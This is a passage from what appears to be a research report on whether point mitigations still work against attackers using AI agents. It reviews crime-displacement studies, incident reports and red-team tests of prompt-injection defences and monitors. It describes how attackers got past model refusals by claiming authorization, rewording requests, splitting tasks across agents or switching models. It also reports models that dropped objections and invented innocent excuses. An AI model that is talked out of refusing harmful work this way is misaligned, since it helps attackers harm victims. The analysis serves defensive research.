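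Banks later added one-time passcodes to protect remote payments, and criminals responded by tricking customers into revealing them. UK Finance counted 3.2 million cases of remote purchase fraud in 2025, up from 1.4 million in 2016, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132. Criminals now need more than twice as many cases to take about the same amount. Other criminals persuade customers to send the money themselves, and losses from these scams rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. The *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) describes the same pattern across Europe, where strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed to stop, but criminals are increasingly manipulating payers.

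The shift was faster in the United States. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) compares 2015 with 2016, when the share of in-person spending that used chips rose from 3.2% to 26.4%. In-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, and remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

Growth in online shopping explains only part of the increase, because remote fraud also rose as a share of remote spending, from about 15 cents per $100 to 19 cents. At 2015 fraud rates, spending in 2016 would have produced about $3.8 billion each of in-person and remote fraud. Actual in-person fraud was about $0.9 billion lower and remote fraud about $0.8 billion higher, so the rise in one nearly cancelled the fall in the other. Gerdes and colleagues caution against reading much into two years of data, and they think a growing supply of more sophisticated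 online fraud techniques probably contributed. It is also impossible to tell from national totals whether the same criminals switched to remote fraud or new ones took it up.

### Why many offenders do not switch

In *Understanding Crime Displacement*, Cornish and Clarke (1987) explain partial displacement by each crime's "choice-structuring properties", the features that determine whether it suits a particular person: the knowledge, equipment, time and planning it takes, what it pays, how likely and severe the punishment is, and whether the person finds it morally acceptable. An offender who can no longer commit one crime will switch only if another has properties that suit them. A casual shoplifter whose local supermarket improves its security is unlikely to travel to a distant one, and even less likely to take up forgery.

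Hesseling's review of earlier studies, *Displacement*, similarly finds that offenders are most likely to switch to an alternative crime when they already know it or when it shares the properties of the original. Card fraud fits this well. A criminal with stolen card details can make remote purchases without making a counterfeit card or entering a shop, so the new crime is in some ways easier than the old one.

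Skill is one limit on offenders' ability to switch to another route. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, most offenders learn from other offenders and from their own experience, and only highly motivated ones are likely to make the effort to learn something new. Even they need time to learn, so crime falls for a while.

But many offenders stop for other reasons. Only 43% of the burglars Bennett and Wright interviewed for a 1984 study said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. After a crackdown on street prostitution in London, many of the women gave up the trade, which they had taken up because it was an easy way to make money. Drug dealers may avoid a new area because rivals control it. Ignorance of how to commit the next crime isn't the obvious obstacle in any of these cases.

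In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd attribute diffusion to offenders who don't know how far the extra risk extends and who exaggerate how much the rewards have fallen relative to the effort. So these offenders avoid even targets that are no better protected than before.

Barnes describes research finding that offenders are mobile, flexible and able to commit many kinds of crime, which complicates the account based on skill. If most offenders can already commit several kinds of crime and displacement is still only partial, then motive and risk must matter more than skill, and an agent that adds skill would make less difference.

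### If an agent supplies the skills

None of these studies included offenders who had AI agents, so any conclusion about agents is an inference. If a lack of skill, time or familiarity stops some offenders from switching, an agent that supplies them should make switching more common. The agent would make the specialist in the three-route example more like the generalist. The effect should be largest for determined attackers who know only one method, and smaller for well-funded groups that can already hire the skills they need.

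Agents could also undo some of the benefit that remains after displacement. UK criminals now have to deceive far more cardholders to steal the same amount, which would be less of a burden if software did the deceiving. Diffusion could also shrink, because an attacker who can easily check thousands of targets is less likely to avoid an unprotected one by mistake.

The low displacement rates from street crime may be a poor guide to computer attacks. Burglars have to travel and drug dealers have to worry about rivals' territory, but neither limit applies to someone attacking over the internet. The card figures, which involve remote crime for money, show more displacement than the typical anti-burglary project.

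Still, an agent doesn't give its user a motive for crime, although making a crime easier may tempt people who would not otherwise have bothered. It also doesn't automatically provide access to the target, and some routes need an insider or someone physically present. The user can still go to prison, and an arrest closes every route that person was using unless the agent keeps running or someone else takes over.

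## What incident reports and recovered logs show about attackers using agents

None of the offenders in the crime studies used an AI agent, but since 2025 AI companies and security firms have published many cases of attackers who do. A case can show one agent working through many stages of an attack, an attacker changing approach after a control hindered the first attempt, or only familiar work done faster. The argument about point mitigations depends mostly on changes of approach, which are also the hardest to document because outsiders usually see the route that worked and not the ones the attacker abandoned.

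### Logs from attackers' machines

Programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep a record of the user's instructions on the computer where they run. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of "a significant corpus" of such records from attackers. The attackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The analysis describes about ten operations, run by people ranging from a Russian-speaking fraudster to users who may have been legitimate security testers. The logs are better evidence about safeguards than most breach reports because they include refusals, arguments and failed attempts.

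Safeguards gave little protection, whichever model the attackers used. Talos found that most users got past them without elaborate tricks, by claiming to own the target or to have permission to test it. Others split the work into pieces that looked harmless one at a time. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided their attacks among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which was given the overall goal. They broke into several systems, mostly in Southeast Asia, with almost no sign of a refusal. A monitor that linked the requests might have had a better chance of stopping them than safeguards that judged each request alone.

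Another operator wanted to email a huge collection of old addresses to find out which still worked. The model warned that the plan was close to phishing. When the operator replied that the addresses belonged to former users of the operator's own site, the model withdrew its objection. It also invented an innocent explanation for lists whose names suggested they came from other companies. Talos found public records that cast doubt on the operator's story.

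In both cases the safeguard relied on the user's claim about who owned a system or a list, and a criminal can make that claim as easily as an honest tester. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that the models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support people who look for security flaws for a living.

### After a refusal

Some models did refuse. One Spanish-speaking attacker had built a long-running agent to find flaws in small apps inside the messaging service Telegram, apparently to steal cryptocurrency. The first model resisted, and the attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade it before switching to an "uncensored" model (one without the usual refusals), which did the work quickly. The agent then went through a list of apps on its own. It copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred wallet records from one app and prepared a withdrawal.

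This is a simple case of substitution. The first model kept refusing, but the attacker lost only the time spent arguing with it, because another model was good enough for the same work.

Refusals hindered a less skilled attacker more. Another user in the Cisco Talos logs was building a tool to knock websites offline with floods of traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hacked Android televisions. The user understood little of the code the model had written. By the time the model objected strongly, it had already delivered a basic working version. But from then on, the user had to argue with the model over every repair, which someone who could program would have made without asking.

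Rewording a request takes less effort than changing models. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, analyses more than 1,000 agent sessions that an attacker left on someone else's hacked server. The server's owner noticed the break-in and copied the attacker's files, which documented breaches of at least 14 companies. Across all the sessions, Claude flagged nine violations of its usage policy and Codex flagged one. The attacker usually got past these objections by softening the wording and insisting that the work was an authorised test.

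Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that most of the ten refusals came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. The attacker kept asking and eventually got a list of options, including extortion and selling access to the companies' networks. This step seems like a good place for a control because every route to a profit needs it in some form, but the control is of little use if the attacker can get past it by continuing to ask.

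The models in that case were at least a generation old, and newer ones may refuse more often. OALABS doubts that more refusals would have stopped the attacker, since less restrictive models could probably have done the same work. It also argues against broadening refusals, which already hinder its own researchers.

Closing an attacker's account should be a stronger control than refusing a request, because it ends everything the attacker does through that account. It is less effective when the attacker uses stolen access. Programs connect to paid AI services with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several groups that ran Claude on keys stolen from the company's customers. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys. An extortion group used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack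 other organisations. The customer pays for the work and appears to be responsible for it, and cancelling the key interrupts the customer's service as well as the attack. These cases don't prove that the attackers were reacting to bans, since they could have stolen keys just to avoid paying.

### One agent across many stages

Anthropic published the two best-known early cases in 2025. In August it described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from 17 organisations and extort them. SmarterArticles' *Twenty Minutes, Seventeen Organizations* recounts how the agent researched targets, moved through their networks and copied out data. The agent also analysed financial records to work out what a victim might pay. One agent therefore carried out nearly every stage of the attack, but the case offers no evidence that the attacker changed approach in response to a security control.

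In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations at once and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for instance to approve moving from research to a break-in or to decide which data to take. They also had to check the results, because the agent exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

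Outside experts disputed how much had changed. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else could. The researcher Kevin Beaumont said that the attackers were not inventing anything new. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that others could use to check its account. Its 2026 report includes some. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because an agent can carry out nine steps in ten while a person makes the few choices that decide whether the attack succeeds.

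By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. In about 34 hours, a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts. Agents did nearly all the work. Attackers no longer have to build the software that coordinates such agents, because some of it is free to download. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives advice on intrusions by attackers who use ready-made security-testing agents.

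*From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026), by Google's analysts, describes another fast operation. An attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a group of agents from a programming chatbot, a prompt and files of prepared instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the agents took thousands of login credentials in under six hours. They fixed their own errors and changed internet addresses without an operator. According to ITPro, an operation of this scale and speed usually takes a larger group with more resources.

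In the Google case, the agents mainly sped up the attacker's work. The attacker was already inside when the agents started, and the prepared instructions set out the scanning and theft in advance. The changes of address are a small exception, because they would defeat a defender who blocks one address at a time.

Symantec, a security company, found a wider-ranging agent that had about 74 tools and could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). Its instructions covered finding targets, breaking in, stealing credentials, installing cryptocurrency miners and reinfecting machines that their owners had cleaned. It ran on AI services that strangers had left exposed, which also protected its operators from account bans. Symantec caught it with a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service.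 The decoy captured the instructions but did not run the attacker's tools, so Symantec learned what the agent was designed to do but not what it achieved.

In simpler cases, the attacker uses AI to repeat one method many times. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* reports that an operation called Bissa scanner recorded more than 900 successful exploits with help from Claude Code. A French-speaking attacker in the Cisco Talos logs built a similar system around a publicly known flaw in web software, pointed it at 9,180 hosts and collected data from 54. A point mitigation can still work well against this sort of attacker. Patching that flaw would probably have protected a company from the French-speaking attacker's system, because it moved on to the next host when the exploit failed.

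An agent found on an attacker's computer may also have played no part in the attack. One Turkish-speaking user in the logs ran a network of up to 582 hijacked machines that mined cryptocurrency. AI was used across this person's servers, but the recovered conversations do not connect it to the mining programs.

### Changes of approach during an attack

The 2026 Anthropic report includes one case in which agents responded directly to a defence. A Russian espionage operation, which Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents checked whether security products had started to detect its malware. If so, they altered and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it, then prepared it for use again. People still chose the targets and refined the agents' instructions.

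This gives attackers much less reason to reuse tools, and Lockheed Martin's defence in 2009 depended on that reuse. The attackers used to have to rework their tools by hand after each new detection. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get round detections faster than defenders can write them. But the agents replaced only a program and left the rest of the attack unchanged, so the attackers would still have had to get past any control on a later step, such as registering a new device to a victim's account.

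The same operation sent fraudulent emails and also broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi, redirecting guests to its own servers. The attackers therefore had more than one way to reach people, but there is no sign that they turned to hotels because a mail filter had stopped them.

Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* summarises a case in which an agent's first exploit failed because it did not suit the target's configuration. Without further instructions, the agent looked for more valuable targets, picked a different software product and obtained exploit code for it. Changing exploits did not get the agent past the login controls it then met, but the human attacker carried on by going back to conventional methods against other systems.

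Reports often use the word "pivot" for changes like this, but in security it also means moving from one system to the next. Sysdig, a cloud security company, documented an attack in May 2026 in which an agent went from a single software flaw to an internal database in four pivots of this second kind. An agent can make many such moves without meeting a control that forces it to switch approach.

An attacker who can try many routes may still fail on all of them. A Russian-speaking group that used to attack hotel booking systems began targeting AI companies in 2026. In a case of agent hijacking, it planted instructions in one company's automated testing system, which then disclosed the keys it held. The group next tried variations of this method on about thirty AI companies in four days. According to Anthropic, the group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and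 all of them failed. This is Anthropic's account of its own security, and it does not establish whether the group was stopped by one shared control or by a dozen separate ones.

### How much the user's skill still matters

Cisco Talos and Anthropic reach different conclusions about how much an attacker's skill matters. Talos found that skill largely determined what attackers got out of AI. Experts built impressive attack platforms and systems for finding unknown flaws, while beginners could produce tools that worked to some extent but could not improve them. Anthropic's report has a section headed "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

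Many examples in the logs support Talos's view. The bulk emailer knew a lot about email but little about programming, and left nearly all the engineering to the AI. The resulting system failed a basic email authentication check throughout the recorded period, until Gmail began to limit its messages, and the AI spent much of its time fixing faults it had introduced. An inexperienced tester had an agent try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. Another user told an agent to take over a server. The agent seemed to crash the server repeatedly but never gained control. One would-be bug hunter kept telling the model to be creative, without suggesting where to look.

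The attacker who breached 14 companies is the strongest example on the other side. According to Help Net Security, this person often gave instructions as vague as "recon this", and Claude researched the targets, wrote the exploits and collected the data. It also wrote a report on each success, estimating what the data was worth. Yet the logs contain no evidence that the attacker made any money. The attacker also revealed identifying details by asking the same agent to edit a CV with a full name on it and later confirming a home internet address.

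Some of the disagreement comes from how each organisation found its cases. Anthropic chose the most notable ones and states that they are not typical, so a beginner who got nowhere would not appear. Talos's cases came from whatever careless people left exposed. Also, not all the attackers Anthropic described were beginners. Two members of one Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates, but they were studying computing and one had been an intern at a security company.

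Anthropic also acknowledges that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as which targets to attack and how to make money from the results. In several of the most serious breaches in its report, a person directed every step of the operation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched a year of AI-enabled attacks to ATT&CK, and its results challenge the assumption that technical sophistication or a wide range of techniques shows how dangerous an attacker is.

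In the three-route example, the generalist could finish any of the routes in a few hours. A beginner with an agent in 2026 does not seem able to do that yet. The agent makes every route easier to start, but the beginner still gets stuck on many of them, and a skilled user with the same agent gets stuck less often. Point mitigations should therefore lose the most value against skilled attackers. Stronger models may change this. The OALABS attacker used old models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable or Mythos, its strongest models.

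### Who is missing from the record

Both sets of recovered logs exist because attackers made mistakes. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private machine and keeps it secure leaves nothing for Talos or OALABS to find and nothing in an AI company's records. An AI company's safeguards also matter least for these attackers, so published cases probably understate how many attackers avoid those safeguards.

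Incident reports can also err in the other direction, by understating how often refusals stop attackers. A person who met a refusal and gave up would rarely appear in a report about breaches. The Telegram attacker's case shows that a refusal can lead to substitution, but nobody knows how many others stopped. Few reports give the number of targets an attacker failed to breach. Anthropic's hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, or 33%, while the French-speaking attacker in the Talos logs collected data from 54 of 9,180 hosts, or 0.6%. With rates this far apart, a list of victims reveals little about an attacker's chances of success.

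Most of these reports come from companies with something to sell. Cisco, Google and Symantec sell security products, and Biasini advised in Axios against trusting the models' own safeguards. Google's language grew stronger over the year. *Adversaries Leverage AI for Vulnerability Exploitation, Augmented Operations, and Initial Access* (2026), published in May, described "industrial-scale" use of AI, and Google titled its November update *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026). Anthropic has reason to show that it catches criminals, and perhaps also that its models are powerful. Talos counts the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face as a sign that the era of agent attackers has arrived, but no outside adversary directed those agents. METR (2026) found that they were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored.

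*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 attacks between January 2023 and mid-November 2026 in which the attackers used AI or were credibly suspected of using it. At least two independent publishers reported only 57 of them. AI assisted a person in 197 cases, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25. The share in which AI did attack work itself rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. Part of that rise may come from changes in reporting, because the database counts published reports and security firms may now be looking harder for agents.

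To show how common agents are, a count must also include ordinary attacks. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) recorded 8.1 million hacking attempts on a decoy server over about three months, and eight of them may have come from AI agents. The trial ended by early 2025, before all the cases described here, so it is too old to show how common such attacks are now.

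## Red-team tests of single defences against adaptive attackers

Incident reports seldom include the number of attempts a safeguard stopped, but red-team tests measure it. People or programs attack a system with its owner's permission and count how often they succeed. Most of the tests below concern agent hijacking, and a few concern jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse.

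### Fixed lists and adaptive tests

The easiest way to test a new defence is to run a fixed list of known attacks against it, but this usually overstates the protection. The attacks were written for older systems, and the developers may have trained the defence on the same or similar attacks. The list also stays the same when its attacks fail, whereas a real attacker would try something else. In an adaptive test, attackers revise their attacks to suit the defence until they succeed or run out of attempts.

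CAISI compared older and adaptive attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. The model had looked much more robust than its predecessor against the older attacks, the best of which hijacked it 11% of the time in simulated office tasks. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had set aside for testing. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging systems, which they had not been written for.

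### Twelve defences tested one at a time

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest adaptive test of published defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences separately and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

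The defences belong to four families. Prompting defences add text to the model's input to keep it on the user's task. Training defences teach the model to resist attacks by showing it examples of them. The filters in this study are separate models that look for attacks. Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

| Family | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
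|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 95% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

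The figure for MELON assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. Without that knowledge, attacks succeeded 76% of the time, so secrecy gave only a little protection. The figure for Data Sentinel measures how well the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's, and it was about the same as with no defence.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was widest for two of the prompting defences. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

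This contrast depends heavily on the underlying model. The 1% comes from using Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attacks got past Spotlighting 28% of the time and adaptive ones 99%. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, fixed attacks never worked, with or without Spotlighting, so they could not show whether Spotlighting helped. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without Spotlighting and 47% with it. This suggests that Spotlighting helps on this one model, although the attack's results varied a lot from run to run.

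Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants did not know that some of the agents had defences, but they could watch how an agent reacted and revise their attacks. Together they beat all 40 challenges. In 29 scenarios where an automated attack was also run, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%. The best individual participant succeeded in 75%.

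Most submissions failed, however. In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded when MELON protected it. In several other challenges, a larger share succeeded with a defence than without one, probably more because of who took part and how hard they tried than because the defence did any harm.

Nasr and colleagues gave the automated attacks ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They tested most defences on the benchmarks their developers had used, so a defence with a 71% attack success rate isn't necessarily better than one with 95%. They also left out designs in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text, because attacks on those were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The results therefore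 apply to defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text, not to those that restrict what an agent can do after reading it.

### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in Google's tests of its own models. The researchers attacked versions of Gemini that could read a simulated user's email or calendar. The attacker wanted private details, such as a passport number, from the user's earlier conversation. A single planted message had to work on many users whose conversations the attacker had never seen. In every setting, at least one of three automated attacks succeeded in over 70% of test conversations against Gemini 2.0 with no added defences. Producing a highly successful message cost less than $10.

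Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of these attacks paired with the correct response. On 1,799 test prompts containing attacks written for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But when the attacks could adapt to the new model, the strongest one succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar setting, compared with 100% against Gemini 2.0. In the email setting, its success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. Google had used the email tool in training but not the calendar tool, which may explain the difference. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive test.

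The training did help against weaker attacks. In the calendar setting, the success rate of one kind fell from 98.6% to zero. On average, the three attacks succeeded about 47% less often than before.

Adding a second defence had a much larger effect on the strongest attack. The team placed a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar setting, the warning cut the attack's success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had reduced the rate against the older Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, so most of the protection seems to have come from the warning rather than the training.

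This result is surprising because prompting defences did so badly in the other study. The warning probably worked because it named exactly what the attacker wanted. Shi and colleagues think the warning probably fits their simple test too closely and may do worse against more complex attacks. It could also hinder users who want the agent to share such details with someone they trust. The two studies share seven authors, so their agreement about adaptive testing is not fully independent evidence.

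### Public competitions

Competitions attract many attackers who had no part in building the defences. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one in March and April 2025, with sponsors that included the UK's AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the 2025 paper on the results, reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers got every model to produce every kind of forbidden behaviour tested. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

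A later competition tested only hijacking and set a harder task. Attackers had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and give the user a final reply that showed no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, notes that more capable models were not consistently more robust.

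For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants did not run out of attacks that worked. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on the other models in the competition. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Shared weaknesses like these are another reason not to count two models as two independent layers of defence.

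Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message. The participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would have to find out. But the participants couldn't follow up on the agent's response within a conversation, as they might in a longer attack.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the competition between late 2025 and August 2026, as well as a new three-week contest that offers prizes for hijacking agents in the form customers use.

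### Repeated attempts

An attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

Measured success rates rise more slowly over repeated attempts than they would if all attempts were independent and equally likely to work. CAISI repeated each of its attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for up to 100 attempts on Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat gives results for up to 200 on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic reports a test of up to 15 attempts on the newer Claude Fable 5.1. The last column below shows the rate that independent, equally likely attempts would produce, calculated from the single-attempt rate.

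| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

The tests used different attacks, so the table can't show which model is safest. But results varied widely between targets, which an average would hide. No attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding setting, even after 200 attempts. In the hijacking competition, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios counted in the results. Repeated attempts help an attacker a lot in settings where a model occasionally fails, but hardly at all where it resists consistently.

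### Results for 2026 models

The newest models do much better against known attacks, although results still vary widely between companies. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts from a fixed set of attacks would succeed 2.0% of the time against its Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested Claude Fable 5.1 with a larger set of 1,804 attacks that had worked well across models. The attack success rate after 15 attempts was 1.0%, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest.

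Fable 5.1 did far worse against an attack program that had trained on the test scenarios. The program made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and succeeded at least once in 31. A stronger version succeeded at least once in 38 and in 57% of its attempts overall. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because a real attacker would not know the target so well.

Almost all of these successes were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a separate filter flags a request that looks like hacking. Every success by the stronger program was against Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. The filter, which is meant to prevent misuse by the user, had apparently made agent hijacking easier.

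Tests of Claude Opus 5 support the same conclusion. The original program succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios when Anthropic tested the model without this fallback, and in 27 when it later turned the fallback on. However, Fable 5.1 itself may be less robust than its perfect record suggests, because Gray Swan had trained the original program against earlier Claude models and did not adapt it to the new one.

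Further safeguards reduced the number of successful attempts more than the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded. When Anthropic added a monitor that checks incoming text for injected instructions, the stronger attack program's success rate fell from 57% to 13% of attempts. But the program still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38.

In a separate test of browser agents, Anthropic combined this monitor with another that blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded in any of 110 scenarios. However, the attacks had been developed against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and each scenario allowed only ten attempts. The result is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well the monitors would stop an attacker who adapts to both.

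*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and five defences against 56 prepared attack scenarios. On an especially hard subset, stronger protective instructions in the prompt cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while separate safety filters left it at about 44%. Given how Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching fared, an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more than 14.3% of the time.

### Another input or another route

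Each scenario in these tests fixed the attacker's goal, target and entry point. An attacker who had to hijack an email assistant through a planted message, for example, could change only the contents of that message. The tests therefore show attackers finding another input that gets past a control, but not substitution, which here would mean getting the same emails another way, such as by stealing the user's password.

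If an attacker can get past a filter by rewording, the filter has failed at its own job and the attacker doesn't need another route. Few of the controls in the red-team tests worked as designed against a determined attacker, so the results can't confirm that point mitigations lose value even when they work as designed.

The tests also show little about how much a general-purpose agent would help an attacker. The automated attackers were specialised programs, and their success depended on persistence at one task rather than an ability to do many kinds of work. In 2025 a crowd of people still beat the best of these programs.

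Still, the competition results suggest how much a choice of routes could help an attacker. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios, but if several scenarios led to the same goal, an attacker would need only one of them to be among those 13.

### What an imperfect filter is still worth

Defenders reply that an imperfect filter can still be useful. Shi and colleagues argue that combining defences makes attacks require more resources and pushes attackers towards methods that are easier to detect. Even Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful in practice against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

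Their data give this argument some support. When their automated attack succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 tries. With the PIGuard filter in place, successful attacks typically needed 46 tries, and the attack failed altogether in 29% of scenarios. That is a real obstacle for a person writing each attack by hand, but a small one for a program. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

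The case is stronger if failed attempts can raise an alarm, as in Lohn's model. Suppose each failure has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out. An attacker who succeeds in 57% of attempts, as the stronger program did against Fable 5.1, would have about a 4% chance of being caught before succeeding. At a 13% success rate, as with Anthropic's monitor, that chance rises to about 25%. The monitor barely changed the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded, but it would make the attacker about seven times as likely to be caught first.

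This benefit depends on where the failed attempts happen. In Google's calendar test, the strongest attack on Gemini 2.5 took 2,160 queries to develop. The AI company that hosts the model could notice those queries, but a victim would have received only the finished message.

An attacker could also keep failed attempts hidden from the company by practising on a downloaded model, but the competition results suggest that this would not work well against the most robust models. None of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, a downloadable model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. To beat the most robust hosted models, an attacker probably has to practise on them or on others nearly as robust, where the company running the model might see the failures.

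## What a monitor can detect when a task is spread over many requests

The company that hosts a model can search its records for failed attempts, but some attackers may never send a request that should be blocked. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks four questions, about ticket security features, printing images at home, photos for online listings, and resale sites. Together, the answers could help a person sell fake concert tickets. But collectors, photographers and fans might ask any one of these questions, so a filter that lets each one through is working as designed.

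When a task is spread over many requests, an attacker can get everything the task needs even if the monitor checking each request works as intended. Most of the filters in the red-team tests, by contrast, did not work as intended. Making the monitor stricter doesn't help much, because a company that refused every question that could be part of such a task would mostly be refusing honest people.

A stateful monitor judges each request together with earlier ones, so it may detect a task that is spread across them. Anthropic, for example, uncovered the 2025 campaign against about thirty organisations by combining evidence from separate sessions. It is difficult, however, to tell which requests belong to the same task.

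### When the company can follow each user

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested the easiest case, in which the company can trace every request to a stable account. They had to write new questions because two Claude models answered over 99.9% of those in a leading test set on dangerous knowledge, so an attacker would have no reason to disguise them. They kept 50 biology questions from 4,800 candidates. Safety-trained models refused these questions and weak models got them wrong, but strong models with little safety training in this area agreed on the answers. They also added 15 cybersecurity questions.

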